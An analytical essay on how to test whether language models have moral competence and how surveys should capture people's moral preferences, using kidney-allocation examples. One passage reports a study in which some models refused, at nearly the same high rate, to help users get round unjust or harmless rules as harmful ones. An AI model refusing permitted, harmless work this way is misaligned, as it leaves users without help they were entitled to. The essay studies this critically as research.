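If a respondent accepts more civilian deaths when the civilians are willing, consent seems to be affecting the verdict in the right way. When the respondent is a language model, this could be evidence that the model can tell what matters morally, or only that the people who wrote its training text would have said the same.

Kilov and colleagues separate these possibilities with an analogy from mathematics. A program that perfectly predicted how people answer arithmetic questions would reproduce their mistakes, such as the belief that multiplication always makes a number larger, so it would be bad at arithmetic. Similarly, a model that condemned slavery would be a poor guide to what educated Romans thought about it, even if its own moral judgement were good.

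### Right answers for the right reasons

*A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (Haas et al., Nature, February 2026) defines competence as requiring a model to give appropriate answers because of the morally relevant considerations. In an account of the paper in UAB Reporter (2026), his university's news site, co-author Joshua May, who teaches philosophy, says that many people prefer an AI's ethical reasoning even to that of the Ethicist column in the New York Times, but that plausible advice doesn't prove understanding.

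Haas and colleagues describe three obstacles to testing for competence. They call the first the facsimile problem. *Google proposes a new method to test whether AI understands ethics* explains that nobody can tell from a piece of ethical advice alone whether the model reasoned its way there or repeated something from its training text. That text includes the standard test questions and much commentary on them.

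The second obstacle is that many considerations bear on a moral question, and their importance depends on the context. Lying to a spouse is usually wrong, but not if the lie protects a surprise party. The third is that moral standards differ between cultures and areas of life, so there may be no single set of correct answers. Haas and colleagues think this may call for an international effort to write tests for particular cultures.

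Some of the proposed tests are adversarial, using unfamiliar questions designed so that a model that guesses at the expected answer will get them wrong. In one example, artificial insemination makes a father the half-brother of his own child, as would happen if a man donated sperm to his son's wife. The case superficially resembles incest, so a model that relied on the resemblance might object to incest that hasn't happened.

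Other tests could confirm that a model's verdicts depend on the morally relevant details of a scenario. Researchers would give the model many versions of the scenario, changing those details in some and irrelevant ones in others. The verdict on a lie should change if the lie is told to keep a surprise party secret, but not if it is told on Tuesday instead of Monday. Researchers would also vary the wording and format, because models have given opposite answers to the same question in multiple-choice and open-ended form.

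No single result of this kind proves that a model answered *because* of the right consideration. The model might have learned only that parties excuse lies, but that explanation would become hard to maintain if its verdicts kept changing in the right way across many unfamiliar cases. We rely on much the same evidence with people, who often can't say why they judge as they do. May doesn't think current systems are morally competent, but thinks future ones might be.

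### Finding the relevant facts

Kilov and colleagues had already tested part of this ability in 2025. In their first experiment, six models and 22 members of the public analysed twelve short cases from earlier research. Another 590 people then compared pairs of analyses without knowing which came from a model. None of the models did significantly worse than the public on any of the five skills in Kilov and colleagues' definition of competence, and GPT-4o did better on four.

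Published cases tend to include words like "steal" that reveal what is at stake, so the second experiment used twelve new cases with no morally loaded language and with irrelevant details added. The table converts the published estimates into the chance that a judge would prefer the model's list of relevant facts to a human's.

| Model | Published cases | New cases with irrelevant details |
|---|---|---|
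| GPT-4o | 58% | No significant difference |
| OpenAI o1 | 56% | No significant difference |
| DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53% | 41% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | No significant difference | 45% |
| Llama 3.3 | No significant difference | No significant difference |

These gaps are modest, and the researchers used only the best human answer to each case, which favoured the humans. The irrelevant details may also not have caused the change. The cases in the second experiment were new, so the models could not have had them in their training data, and different people wrote the human answers. Professional philosophers, who took part only in the second experiment, did no better than the public. Either ordinary people are as good as philosophers at finding what matters, or the ordinary people who judged the answers can't recognise a better one.

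Newer models seem much harder to distract. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (Kilov, Yanik Guyot and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on 1,000 computer-generated cases. Each model listed the morally relevant features of a case twice, first from the case alone and then with added noise (an emotional story, irrelevant details or an unrelated conversation). The two lists' average similarity in meaning was between 0.80 and 0.86, depending on the model, compared with 0.57 to 0.69 for lists from unrelated cases. A tiny model from 2024 fell to about the level of unrelated cases under some kinds of noise, so the measure can detect failure.

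The researchers point out that a model which gave the same vague list for every case would score perfectly. Omissions also lower the score only slightly, because the measure finds the closest match on one list for each feature on the other, then averages the results. Suppose a model lists ten features of a kidney case, and after the noise it misses one of them, the pressure that the donor's family put on him. If the other nine match exactly and the closest match for the missing one scores 0.6, the average is still 0.96.

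### Changing the verdict when it should change

A competent respondent also has to change its verdict when something relevant changes. Lazar's *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* describes two studies of this by his research group, which also produced both studies above.

In the first, users asked models for help getting round a rule. In some cases, the rule was unjust, absurd or illegitimate, and helping would have harmed nobody. In control cases, the model had good reason to refuse. OpenAI's GPT models refused at nearly the same high rate in both kinds of case. Grok made the opposite mistake and helped with many harmful requests too, while Claude and Gemini distinguished the cases better.

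A model that refuses regardless of what the rule is like isn't responding to whether it is just. Lazar thinks these models can do better but that training has made them too deferential. If he is right, the refusals are performance failures. To check, researchers could ask the same models, in a separate conversation, whether each rule is unjust. If the models answered well, they would have the knowledge but fail to act on it.

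The second study tested coherence with "ladders" of seven statements, each clearly better than the one before. One ladder might run from saving one life to saving seven. Models chose between each statement on the ladder and the same unrelated statement 20 times. A model with coherent preferences should choose the ladder's statements more often as they improve. The best models scored 70% to 80% for following this pattern, compared with 10% for a model trained only to predict text.

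Some of the failures may be noise. A share based on 20 choices can have a standard error of up to 11 percentage points, so two neighbouring steps could easily appear in the wrong order even if the model's underlying preferences were coherent. Lazar still sees coherence across cases as the main unsolved problem, and considers competence on single written cases "either solved or solvable".

### Training that makes verdicts steadier

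*Consistency Is Not Validity*, an experiment from October 2026, found that training can make a model's moral verdicts more consistent without improving its judgement. Consistent verdicts alone therefore don't show competence, even if inconsistent ones count against it. The researchers trained Gemma-4 4B, a small open model, on 156 dilemmas from classic novels. The model wrote eight arguments about each dilemma from the standpoint of an assigned ethical theory, then judged them against one another in pairs. Training rewarded the winning arguments, which made similar ones more likely, but did not directly reward consistent verdicts.

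The researchers also tried giving the untrained model four worked examples in its prompt.

| Measure | Before training | After training | Four examples, no training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict changes when the options swap places | 14.3% | 6.6% | 2.1% |
| Sides with the narrator in both versions of a conflict | 45.3% | 44.0% | 26.8% |
| Accepts the user's framing of a problem | 5.2% | 7.5% | 29.0% |
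| Picks the right moral for a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% | Not tested |

Training halved the effect of swapping the options, but the model was no less likely to side with whoever told the story, and slightly more likely to accept the user's assumptions. The researchers suggest that rewarding a model for reaching verdicts teaches it to reach one, and that the premise in the prompt is the easiest to build on. This greater consistency also didn't carry over when the same model compared the quality of two arguments: its preference depended on their order more often after training (38.5% of pairs) than before (29.9%).

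The researchers tested one small model and trained each version only once. The model itself scored how often it accepted the user's framing, though a larger model confirmed that the rate had risen. Matching a fable to its moral is closer to reading comprehension than to judging what someone should do.

Even so, just four arbitrary examples made the verdicts steadier, reducing the 14.3% to 4.3%. Reversing a verdict when the options swap places is still a problem, but a model that stops doing so may only have become more decisive.

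### Moral content or the word "morally"

Researchers can also look inside a model to see what its verdict depends on. In *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026) examined 14 open models of 1 to 14 billion parameters to find out whether the components behind a moral verdict respond to moral content, to any judgement of good and bad conduct, or only to the word "morally".

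The researchers wrote pairs of phrases that differ in a word or two, such as "comforting a crying child at the playground" and "mocking a crying child at the playground". Other pairs concerned prudence, manners, taste or evidence, such as inspecting a tent before a camping trip or forgetting it. They added "is morally" or just "is" to each phrase and measured how strongly the models favoured approving words over disapproving ones to complete the sentence.

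The study focused on *attention heads*, components that carry information from earlier words to later ones. The researchers first picked out ten heads in each model that seemed especially important for moral verdicts. They then gave a model the "mocking" phrase, replaced one head's output with its output for "comforting", and recorded how far the answer moved towards approval.

Those ten heads were just as important for the other standards. Their share of the total effect on moral pairs, divided by their share on the non-moral pairs, was 1.00 with the word "morally" and 0.90 without it. Disabling them removed roughly a fifth to a quarter of the models' preference for the better phrase. On 400 everyday scenarios from an existing ethics test, it removed 37 to 39% of the difference between acceptable and unacceptable behaviour, compared with 1 to 3% for ten randomly chosen heads.

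Other supposedly moral components did mostly respond to the word "morally". Researchers often break a model's internal activity into *features*, patterns they hope correspond to meaningful concepts. The features that seemed to mark moral content were nearly as active for the nonsensical prompt "The harvest after a season of steady rain is morally" as for real moral cases. Without the word "morally", they were far less active even for real moral cases. A researcher who found such a feature in ordinary moral prompts could easily conclude that it represents right and wrong when it mostly detects the word.

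The models also represented which standard applied. Their completions of "is a matter of" matched human annotators' choice of standard 81 to 92% of the time. Liga and colleagues removed the internal direction associated with moral words from eight models. This weakened the preference on moral pairs by 2 to 11% in seven of them and had less effect on other pairs.

So these models' verdicts depended on what the phrase described, but mostly relied on general mechanisms for evaluating anything as good or bad. This is evidence against a separate moral faculty in these models, which the comparison with grammar might suggest. The models could still have competence as Haas and colleagues define it, because a general capacity for evaluation can respond to the right considerations. Psychologists have also long disagreed about whether people's moral judgement is separate from their other evaluations.

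However, the phrases were an easy test. "Mocking" has a negative tone in almost any sentence, so a model could prefer "comforting" without grasping anything about children. Liga and colleagues partly addressed this with pairs that differ in who bears the risk, such as driving off without fastening your child's seatbelt or your own. Across 28 combinations of model and wording (with or without "morally"), the preference for the better behaviour was stronger when others were at risk in 11 and weaker in none. This is some evidence that the models are sensitive to a moral consideration, but they were small and completed phrases without reasoning.

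### Whether a model averages out people's errors

A model's verdicts could be good evidence about people's moral competence even if the model has none of its own. One hopeful argument is that they might even be better evidence than people's own verdicts. Any one person's verdict contains noise, but a language model learns from text by millions of people, so their individual errors should cancel out and leave what they share.

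The argument depends on what kind of errors people make. Suppose that a person's rating of a case is the sum of three parts:

rating = shared considered judgement + shared bias + individual noise.

Averaging over many people removes most of the noise but none of the shared bias. If the wording raises everybody's rating by half a point, the average is also half a point too high.

Errors that only some people share can still limit the accuracy of an average of many people's judgements. People who write about ethics read one another, so they may share some mistakes with those they read. If the errors of any two people have a correlation of r, the variance of the average error can't fall below r times the variance of one person's error. With a correlation of only 0.1, an average of a million people is about as accurate as an average of ten people whose errors are independent.

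A language model's verdicts can differ from the average of the verdicts in its training text. If 60% of the relevant text calls an act permissible, a model that predicted the text perfectly would give "permissible" a probability of 60%. At a low temperature, the same model would output "permissible" almost every time, which reflects only the majority verdict. The model may also rank acts in an order that none of the writers held, because averaging inconsistent choices can create a new ordering.

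Language models learn partly from published writing on moral questions, much of it by people who had time to think, heard objections and revised what they wrote. This writing may be closer to considered judgement than survey answers are. But models also learn from a large amount of hasty text, and nobody knows how far the more careful writing outweighs it.

### High correlations with people's ratings

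The best-known evidence that models reproduce people's moral judgements comes from Dillion and colleagues (2023), who found a correlation of 0.95 between GPT-3.5's ratings of 464 actions and people's average ratings. Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, suspected that the model matched people so closely because the descriptions of the actions resembled its training text. They changed a few words in 30 of the descriptions so that the meaning changed a lot. Half of their 374 participants rated the original actions and the rest rated the new ones, on a scale from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical).

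| Action | People | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting off a local elder's beard to shame him | −2.94 | −3.90 |
| Cutting off a local elder's beard to shave him | +0.48 | −3.82 |
| Setting traps to kill stray cats | −2.78 | −3.96 |
| Setting traps to kill rats | +1.24 | −1.59 |
| Campaigning to release wrongfully convicted prisoners | +2.60 | +3.86 |
| Campaigning to release rightfully convicted prisoners | −1.35 | +3.81 |

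The judgements of all four models that Schröder and colleagues tested correlated with people's at 0.97 or more on the original actions, but at between 0.46 and 0.64 on the new ones. One of the models, Centaur, had received extra training on about ten million human responses from psychology experiments, but it did no better than Llama 3.1, the model it was built from.

Noise in the human averages can't explain the fall, because each average came from nearly 190 people. The range of the ratings matters more, because people had rated all 30 original actions either above +2.3 or below −1.9. The answers of a respondent who only sorted these actions correctly into "good" and "bad" would therefore correlate with the human averages at 0.99. The models' high correlation on these actions shows that they can tell good behaviour from bad, but it is almost no evidence about finer judgements. The same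 may be partly true of the original 0.95, which also covered both clearly moral and clearly immoral behaviour. The new actions were harder because many had ratings near the middle of the scale and some were bizarre, such as rescuing a tree from an injured kitten.

All four models are old by late 2026 standards, and current ones may well distinguish shaming from shaving. But even a newer model that correlated at 0.95 with people's average ratings could misrepresent how much they disagree, so a model giving the same verdict every time is not evidence that people agree. People were deeply divided over the campaign for rightfully convicted prisoners, with a standard deviation of 2.93 points, while GPT-4o-mini's ten answers had a standard deviation of 0.07. Schröder and colleagues cite several other studies in which models failed to reproduce the diversity of human responses.

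### Biases that training adds

The training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot can move its verdicts away from anything in the text it learned to predict. In the Llama 3.1 family, the preferences for inaction and for the word "no" appeared only in the chatbot version. Chiu and colleagues (2026) found in *MoReBench* that models favour particular ethical theories, including a classic form of utilitarianism and Kant's ethics, and suggested that common training methods may be responsible. The layout of a question can also produce an apparent value, as Oh and Demberg found with option labels.

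Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi (2026), in *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers*, question whether developers could solve the problem by removing the biases. They argue that models tend to amplify the most frequent patterns in their training text, including people's biases, and that models also have some biases that people lack. But they doubt two assumptions behind efforts to remove biases: that the biases do no good, and that a model without them would be neutral.

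On the first, they point out that a mental shortcut can suit one situation and not another. For example, a doctor may deliberately mention a treatment's 90% survival rate rather than its 10% mortality rate, given the patient's other treatment options. On the second, they imagine a self-driving car that will hit three pedestrians unless it swerves and hits one. A car biased towards inaction will hit the three. Swerving isn't neutral either, so whoever corrects the bias has to decide what the car should do.

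Removing a framing bias from a model improves its moral judgement only if the correction favours the right answer, and a consistency test can't show which answer that is. Suppose that a model chooses the certain option in one version of the disease problem and the gamble in the other, and that one of these is the right answer to both. The model is right once and wrong once. If developers make it consistent, it will be right both times or wrong both times.

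Dentella and colleagues' case is weaker for effects that nobody would defend. Preferring whichever patient is labelled "(B)" is never useful, and removing that habit at least stops it from hiding any view the model has. Their case is stronger for omission bias. Many people believe on reflection that killing is worse than letting die, so a model trained to treat the two alike would have less of this "bias" but could be further from people's considered judgements.

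### Telling considered judgements from typical answers

To test whether a model tracks people's considered judgements, researchers need cases where those judgements differ from people's first answers. The two agree on most questions, so a high correlation across ordinary cases could mean that the model tracks either one.

A suitable experiment would ask one group of people to answer quickly, with each person seeing only one version of a question. A second group would judge under conditions like those Rawls set for considered judgements, with all the facts, plenty of time and nothing to gain. They would also see every version together and could revise their answers. The researchers would ask the second group again a few weeks later and keep the questions on which their answers were stable. The model would then see one version at a time, like the first group, and the cases would be too new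 to be in its training text.

The table gives invented results for three possible models. The figures for people are the share who approve of the act, and the figures for the models are the probability that each model approves.

| Question | People's first answers | People's considered answers | Model that tracks first answers | Model that is merely consistent | Model that tracks considered answers |
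|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pulling the lever, mentioning the five saved | 60% | 62% | 61% | 50% | 63% |
| Pulling the lever, mentioning the one killed | 40% | 62% | 41% | 50% | 61% |
| Giving the kidney to the younger patient, listed first | 66% | 52% | 65% | 58% | 53% |
| Giving the kidney to the younger patient, listed second | 50% | 52% | 51% | 58% | 52% |

The first model has learned people's typical answers, including the effects of wording and order. The second ignores wording and order but gives an answer halfway between people's first answers. Only the third gives the answer people reach after reflection. Four questions could show this pattern by chance, so it would have to hold across many, including some where reflection raises approval and some where it lowers it. None of the studies above makes this comparison.

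The result would be harder to interpret if people still disagreed after reflection, as they probably would about the trolley, because the model would have no single considered judgement to match. It would have to match the split in opinion, for example by giving approval a probability near 62% when 62% of people approve. Any single verdict it gave would represent only some of those people.

A quicker method would be to show people a model's verdict and its reasons and ask whether they agree. Schröder and colleagues mention a 2025 study in which people rated GPT-4o's moral reasoning slightly above that of an expert ethicist. People who agree after reading the reasons have at least thought about the verdict, but they may agree only because the reasons are well written. To check, researchers could have the same model argue for the opposite verdict and show that argument to a separate group.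 If both groups agreed with what they read, their agreement would be evidence of the model's skill at arguing.

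## Which of the two value elicitation should capture

A model that matched people's considered judgements would be useful to a hospital only if the hospital wanted those judgements, and it might instead want the answers people actually give. Suppose a survey participant says in the morning that patient C should get the kidney, and in the evening that patient D should. The hospital could count both answers, or look for the competence behind them. It might also conclude that there is often no underlying competence to find, or record the change along with the participant's reasons.

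### Taking answers as people give them

Anyone who corrects people's answers gains power over the result. A hospital that discards answers it considers careless could discard the ones it dislikes and still claim that its rule reflects public opinion.

Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, raise a related concern that economists usually address their advice to an imaginary planner who wants to make people better off. They suggest instead treating citizens as employers and public officials as their agents. Citizens who know that their choices depend on context might still want officials to respect those choices. Sugden has developed this into a theory in which people's opportunities to choose take priority over their welfare.

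The argument works best when people choose for themselves. Someone who buys a cake because it was at the front of the counter will eat it herself, but a survey participant chooses between two strangers. As Boerstler and colleagues point out, she may be indifferent between two similar patients, but the patients care which of them she picks. A patient who misses out on a kidney because his name came second has a complaint, and her freedom to choose doesn't resolve it.

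It is also unclear what an uncorrected answer would be. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein imagine a cafeteria whose customers tend to choose whatever the director displays most prominently. The director can't give them what they would have chosen anyway, because some food has to go at the front. Similarly, a survey has to list one patient first. If the hospital refuses to correct the answers, whoever writes the questions has the power instead.

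The hospital could reply that it is holding a vote. Some American states rotate the order of candidates' names between ballots, so that no candidate always benefits from being first. Officials still count votes that people cast on a whim, because a vote doesn't have to be well chosen to count. The hospital could likewise show each order to half the participants and count every answer. Wording is harder to balance this way, because there is no complete list of phrasings from which to draw a fair sample.

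The reply also limits what the hospital can claim. In one of Boerstler and colleagues' controversial pairs, participants chose one patient 52.9% of the time. That patient would win a vote, but the result is very weak evidence of what people think is fair, because participants departed from their own usual choice on that pair about 14% of the time.

### A strict filter for answers

Boerstler and colleagues argue that nobody should get a kidney because of a "temporary mood or whim". That is the best reason to try to capture competence. One way is to filter out unreliable answers, as Rawls's conditions for considered judgements do.

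The economists Bernheim and Rangel (2009), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, proposed a filter for choices in general. It begins by separating the options from the *ancillary conditions*, which are features of the situation that may affect a choice but that the planner treats as irrelevant, such as the order of the options. The planner also decides which situations to admit as evidence. The rule is then roughly:

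x ranks above y if the person never chooses y when x is available.

If the person chooses x in some presentations and y in others, the planner records no ranking of x and y. Bernheim and Rangel think choices deserve respect because they are choices, and they don't claim that this rule reveals a hidden preference. They also prove that their rule draws the most distinctions of any rule that never overrules a choice.

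Suppose a participant makes two choices about who gets a kidney, one between patients A and B and one between C and D. The hospital presents each choice in four ways, varying the question and which patient it names first. The table shows who would get the kidney under each answer.

| Question | Patient listed first | A or B | C or D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who should get the kidney? | A or C | A | C |
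| Who should get the kidney? | B or D | A | C |
| Who should go without it? | A or C | A | C |
| Who should go without it? | B or D | A | D |

The participant favours A by 4 to 0 and C by 3 to 1. What the hospital records depends on its procedure.

| Procedure | A and B | C and D |
|---|---|---|
| Bernheim and Rangel's rule | A above B | No ranking |
| Majority of the four answers | A above B | C above D |
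| A single question | A above B | C above D from any of the first three versions, D above C from the fourth |

A hospital that asked only one question could not tell that the participant was less settled about C and D. If that question were the fourth version, the hospital would also record the opposite of her usual answer.

Bernheim and Rangel considered a majority rule and saw two problems with it. First, the result depends on how we count presentations. If the hospital added three copies of the fourth version in different fonts, and the participant gave the same answer to each, her 3 to 1 majority for C would become 4 to 3 for D. Second, an unusual presentation may be the best one. If only the fourth version explained the patients' chances of survival in a way she understood, the hospital should follow her answer to it and ignore the other three.

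### The filter and random errors

Their own rule has a different weakness when people make random errors. Suppose one participant leans towards C in every presentation but answers against that leaning 14% of the time, and another has no leaning and answers at random. If each answers four times, the chances are as follows.

| Procedure | Leans towards C: records C above D | Leans towards C: records no ranking | Leans towards C: records D above C | No leaning: records a ranking anyway |
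|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bernheim and Rangel's rule | 55% | 45% | Under 0.1% | 12.5% |
| Majority of the four answers | 90% | 9% | 1% | 62.5% |
| A single question | 86% | 0% | 14% | 100% |

The strict rule almost never records the wrong ranking, but it misses nearly half of the real leanings, and it misses more of them with more presentations. With 20 presentations, the participant who leans towards C would have only a 5% chance of choosing C every time.

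Bernheim and Rangel's theory describes what a person is willing to choose in each situation, so it excludes random slips. A hospital could come closer to measuring this by asking each of the four versions five times and taking the most common answer to each before applying the rule. This would raise the chance of recording the participant's real leaning from 55% to 91%, but it would require 20 answers about a single pair of patients.

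If a participant always chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A, asking only about pairs can also let this circle through the filter. Bernheim and Rangel rule out circles by assuming we also know what she would choose from all three patients. If she chooses A, for example, she has chosen A when C was available, so C no longer ranks above A. The kidney surveys asked only about pairs, so this guarantee doesn't apply to them.

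The filter becomes more informative if the hospital can exclude presentations that people misunderstood. Bernheim and Rangel give the example of American visitors to Britain who look the wrong way before stepping into the road. They have failed to notice the traffic, so nobody thinks they are choosing to be hit by a car. Similarly, a participant who sees "Who should go without it?" may click on the patient she wants to save. The hospital could check by asking her who will now get the kidney. If she gets this wrong only in the fourth version, the hospital has good reason to exclude that answer, and the remaining three all favour C. Her misunderstanding justifies the exclusion, so the hospital needs no opinion about which patient she should have chosen.

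### The inner rational agent

A more ambitious way to capture competence is to estimate what people would have chosen if they had made no mistakes. Economists have developed several methods for this, which Infante and colleagues call *preference purification*. Bleichrodt and colleagues, for example, consider a doctor choosing a treatment for an unconscious patient who gave inconsistent answers to an earlier survey about risky treatments. They proposed estimating how far the patient misweighs probabilities and exaggerates losses, then mathematically removing both distortions from the answers.

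Infante and colleagues object that this treats a person as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell. Purification is supposed to recover what the inner agent wants. But psychologists explain choices through processes such as attention and memory, and Infante and colleagues know of no psychological theory in which these processes distort an underlying set of complete and consistent preferences.

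They illustrate the objection with Joe, who chooses cake or fruit depending on which the cafeteria displays more prominently. They then imagine SuperReasoner, who has Joe's tastes but Einstein's intelligence, a computer's memory and Gandhi's self-control. He knows exactly how fruit would benefit his health and how much he would enjoy the cake. But there may be no fact about how much enjoyment a given health benefit is worth, and if there isn't, he can take whichever catches his eye without error. So correcting all of Joe's mistakes might not reveal a preference.

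A participant in a survey about kidney allocation could likewise know everything relevant about two patients and still have no settled view of how many years on the waiting list should outweigh having a young child.

The philosopher Daniel Hausman replied that we can sometimes identify a person's real preference without imagining an inner agent. If Joe generally cares about his health and deeply regrets eating so much sugar, we can reasonably say that he prefers fruit. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden answered in *‘On the Econ within’* (2016) that Joe may also value small pleasures and spontaneity. He regrets the cake when he looks in the mirror, but he might have regretted having to settle for fruit when he was in the cafeteria. If we asked him which situation shows his true self, his answer might also depend on where he was at the time.

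A defender could instead define purified preferences as the ones Joe would have if he were consistent, which doesn't require any hidden mechanism. But he might become consistent in many ways. In an experiment described by Infante and colleagues, students who had been given a coffee mug typically wanted $7.12 to sell it, while students choosing between a mug and money valued it at $3.12. If one person gave both answers, consistency would require a single price but wouldn't determine which one.

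The objection is weaker against Bernheim and Rangel's basic rule, which gives no ranking when choices conflict and so doesn't need an inner agent to resolve them. *On the possibility of an anti-paternalist behavioural welfare economics* (2021) argues that their framework survives Sugden's criticism if we rethink what makes such welfare measurement legitimate. Infante and colleagues call the basic rule "rather unhelpful" and object mainly to what economists add to it. They also accept that some mistakes are uncontroversial, such as paying more than necessary for identical electricity.

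Excluding an answer because the participant misread the question seems just as uncontroversial. The hospital can therefore filter out clear errors, but it can't assume that doing so will leave a complete ranking.

### Preferences that people construct while answering

When people have no ranking beforehand, they may construct one as they answer. Landy and colleagues found that which of two killings was judged worse depended on whether people rated them or compared them. These task reversals are good evidence that people do construct rankings this way. On this view, a better questionnaire can't uncover the real answer, and the hospital has to justify the procedure that produced the answer it got.

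Even careful reflection can create a preference. The statistician Leonard Savage considered two choices between gambles:

- $500,000 for certain, or a 10% chance of $2,500,000 with an 89% chance of $500,000;
- an 11% chance of $500,000, or a 10% chance of $2,500,000.

Savage preferred the first gamble in the first choice and the second gamble in the second choice, which broke the axioms of his own theory. He then redescribed each gamble as a lottery with 100 tickets. In both choices, 89 of the tickets gave the same prize whichever gamble he picked, so he ignored them. With the other 11, each choice was between $500,000 for certain and a 10 in 11 chance of $2,500,000. He preferred the certain money, reversed his second answer, and felt that he had corrected an error.

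Infante and colleagues doubt that he had discovered what he had preferred all along. They think he had added a third description and decided to trust his reaction to it, and that different reflections could have led him to a different answer. He had at most settled on preferences he was willing to live with.

If people sometimes form moral verdicts in this way, the hospital could run its survey like a jury trial. It could give participants the facts, let them hear arguments for both patients, exclude people with a personal interest, and decide how to count the answers before seeing any. Participants would then reach their verdicts fairly, even if they held no view beforehand.

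Infante and colleagues also suggest a modest alternative to purification, which they call *regularisation*. An economist who maps unemployment may have to assign everyone a single home, although some people have two and others have none. This is acceptable if she doesn't claim to have discovered where they really live. A hospital could likewise fit one consistent rule to inconsistent answers if it presents the rule as a simplification.

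Two fair procedures could produce opposite rules. Suppose one hospital asks people to rate patients individually, another asks them to choose between two patients at a time, and each then gives priority to a different kind of patient. A patient who loses out at one hospital can reasonably ask why it didn't use the other's method. A hospital that knows how each method affects the answers could also pick whichever produces the rule it wants.

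A hospital can reduce this problem by committing to several formats in advance and acting only on rankings that are the same in all of them. It could settle the remaining cases by waiting time or by lottery. But this procedure brings back a version of Bernheim and Rangel's filter. The hospital also needs some idea of what makes judgement better, such as knowing the facts, to explain why its procedure is good. In practice, the two approaches may lead to much the same survey.

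Construction also can't explain every judgement. Responses in the kidney experiments were about 99% stable on the easiest comparisons, so participants clearly held some views beforehand. The case for judging the procedure on its own merits is strongest for close comparisons.

### Why an answer changed

Keswani and colleagues argue that the right target depends on why a person's answers changed. A system should follow legitimate changes, such as a new view reached through reflection, and ignore arbitrary ones, such as errors caused by tiredness. Telling them apart is difficult because both can produce the same choices.

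| What the choices show | Possible explanation | Answers to follow |
|---|---|---|
| The participant uses fewer features in later sessions | She is tired and considers only the most important ones | Earlier answers, from when she considered everything |
| The participant uses fewer features in later sessions | Making decisions has helped her work out what matters | Later answers |
| The participant keeps using many features and remains inconsistent | She has not yet formed a view | Future answers, after she has seen more cases |
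| The participant keeps using many features and remains inconsistent | She thinks each case needs complex deliberation | Current answers, after showing her the inconsistencies |

For example, a participant may at first favour patients who are less obese and later stop considering obesity. If she stopped because eight features were too many to compare, the hospital should probably use her earlier answers. If she decided it was unfair to penalise people for their weight, it should use the later ones.

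Some existing programming methods give more weight to a person's latest choices, which would suit a real change of mind, and others are designed to tolerate random errors. But if the participant was tired, giving her latest answers more weight would build the effects of her tiredness into the hospital's rule.

A hospital could avoid choosing too early by recording both a person's leaning and how it changes between versions of the question. In the worked example, it would record that the participant chose C in three of the four versions and D in the one that asked who should go without and listed D first. This keeps information that both the majority rule and the strict filter discard. Anyone who later learned that people often misread that version could reinterpret her answers.

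Keswani and colleagues want researchers to collect people's reasons, which could include the concepts behind their choices or what they want the system to achieve. Boerstler and colleagues similarly suggest asking for explanations and modelling when a participant is undecided or indifferent.

But the reasons people give are not always reliable. The philosophers in Schwitzgebel and Cushman's experiment endorsed different principles depending on the order of the cases they had just judged. Keswani and colleagues asked the participants who finished all five sessions to rank the features and describe their strategy, and found that their answers differed from the rules inferred from their choices.

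A hospital can test a stated reason by treating it as a prediction. If the participant says that obesity shouldn't count, changing only whether a patient is obese should no longer affect her choices. If the change has no effect over several sessions, she probably has changed her mind. If she still favours slimmer patients, she may have misdescribed her rule, or be failing to follow a principle she accepts. The hospital could show her the conflicting answers and ask which she wants to keep.

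Even a detailed record doesn't settle who should get the kidney. The hospital still needs a policy for weak leanings, such as treating anything closer than 4 to 1 as a tie and choosing the patient who has waited longer. That policy needs its own moral justification, because it may give waiting time more influence than participants intended. But the hospital would at least be adopting it openly, whereas a single survey question would not have shown that the call was close.

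### Who decides which features are irrelevant

The hospital has to decide that the moral question was the same in both versions before it can say that a change of presentation reversed somebody's verdict. Bernheim and Rangel suggest testing this by asking whether a feature would stay the same if somebody else made the decision. A car's colour stays the same whoever chooses the car, so it belongs to the option. The time at which a person makes a choice belongs to the act of choosing, so the planner can treat it as an ancillary condition.

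The test gives sensible answers in many kidney cases. Pressure on a donor remains a fact about the donation whoever allocates the kidney, while the order in which a participant read two names doesn't. But the test can fail when a person's duties depend on who she is. Suppose a doctor has promised to help patient D. She may think that she should keep her promise, but that an official who made no promise should choose C. The promise no longer binds the person choosing once the official takes over, so by this test it would be an ancillary condition, even though many people would call it a good moral reason.

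A similar problem can arise without any promise. Suppose the hospital tells a participant that it has provisionally assigned a kidney to C and asks whether to move it to D. She says no. In another version, the hospital has provisionally assigned the kidney to D, and she refuses to move it to C.

If the provisional assignment is irrelevant, the respondent has reversed her verdict, and Bernheim and Rangel's rule yields no ranking. But she may believe that taking a kidney away from someone who expects it is worse than never offering it. If that difference matters, her answers are consistent and express a moral view. If the hospital classified the assignment as irrelevant, the survey could not detect that view.

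Collecting more answers can't settle which classification is right. Infante and colleagues make a similar point about the cafeteria, drawing on the economist Michael Bacharach. Joe may see a choice between "the cake at the front" and "the apple at the back", and his preferences look inconsistent only to someone who has already decided that position doesn't matter. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that we can't separate a person's values from her errors using her behaviour alone, which implies that the hospital has to add an assumption of its own.

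The hospital could ask the participants to decide which choices should count. Bernheim and Rangel point out that answering this question is another choice, and the answer may depend on how the question is asked. A further question to settle that would raise the same problem, with no natural place to stop.

This regress matters less when nearly everyone agrees. It is hard to imagine a participant insisting that the first name on a list deserves the kidney because it is first. For contested features, the hospital can follow Bernheim and Rangel's advice about suspect choices and work out the results with and without them. If its rule is the same whether or not provisional assignments matter, the hospital can leave the question open. If the rule changes, the people responsible for the hospital's allocation policy should settle the moral disagreement in public rather than leave it to whoever analyses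 the data.

### How the target changes the procedure

A hospital's choice of target affects almost every part of its survey.

| | Answers as given | Competence | A fair procedure | Leaning, instability and reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Repetitions** | One answer per person | Several answers to each version, on different days | One final answer, with some repeats to show how much chance affects it | Many answers, especially on close calls |
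| **Wording and order** | Balance the versions across participants | Show each participant several versions | Choose the formats before seeing any results | Show several versions and record the answer to each |
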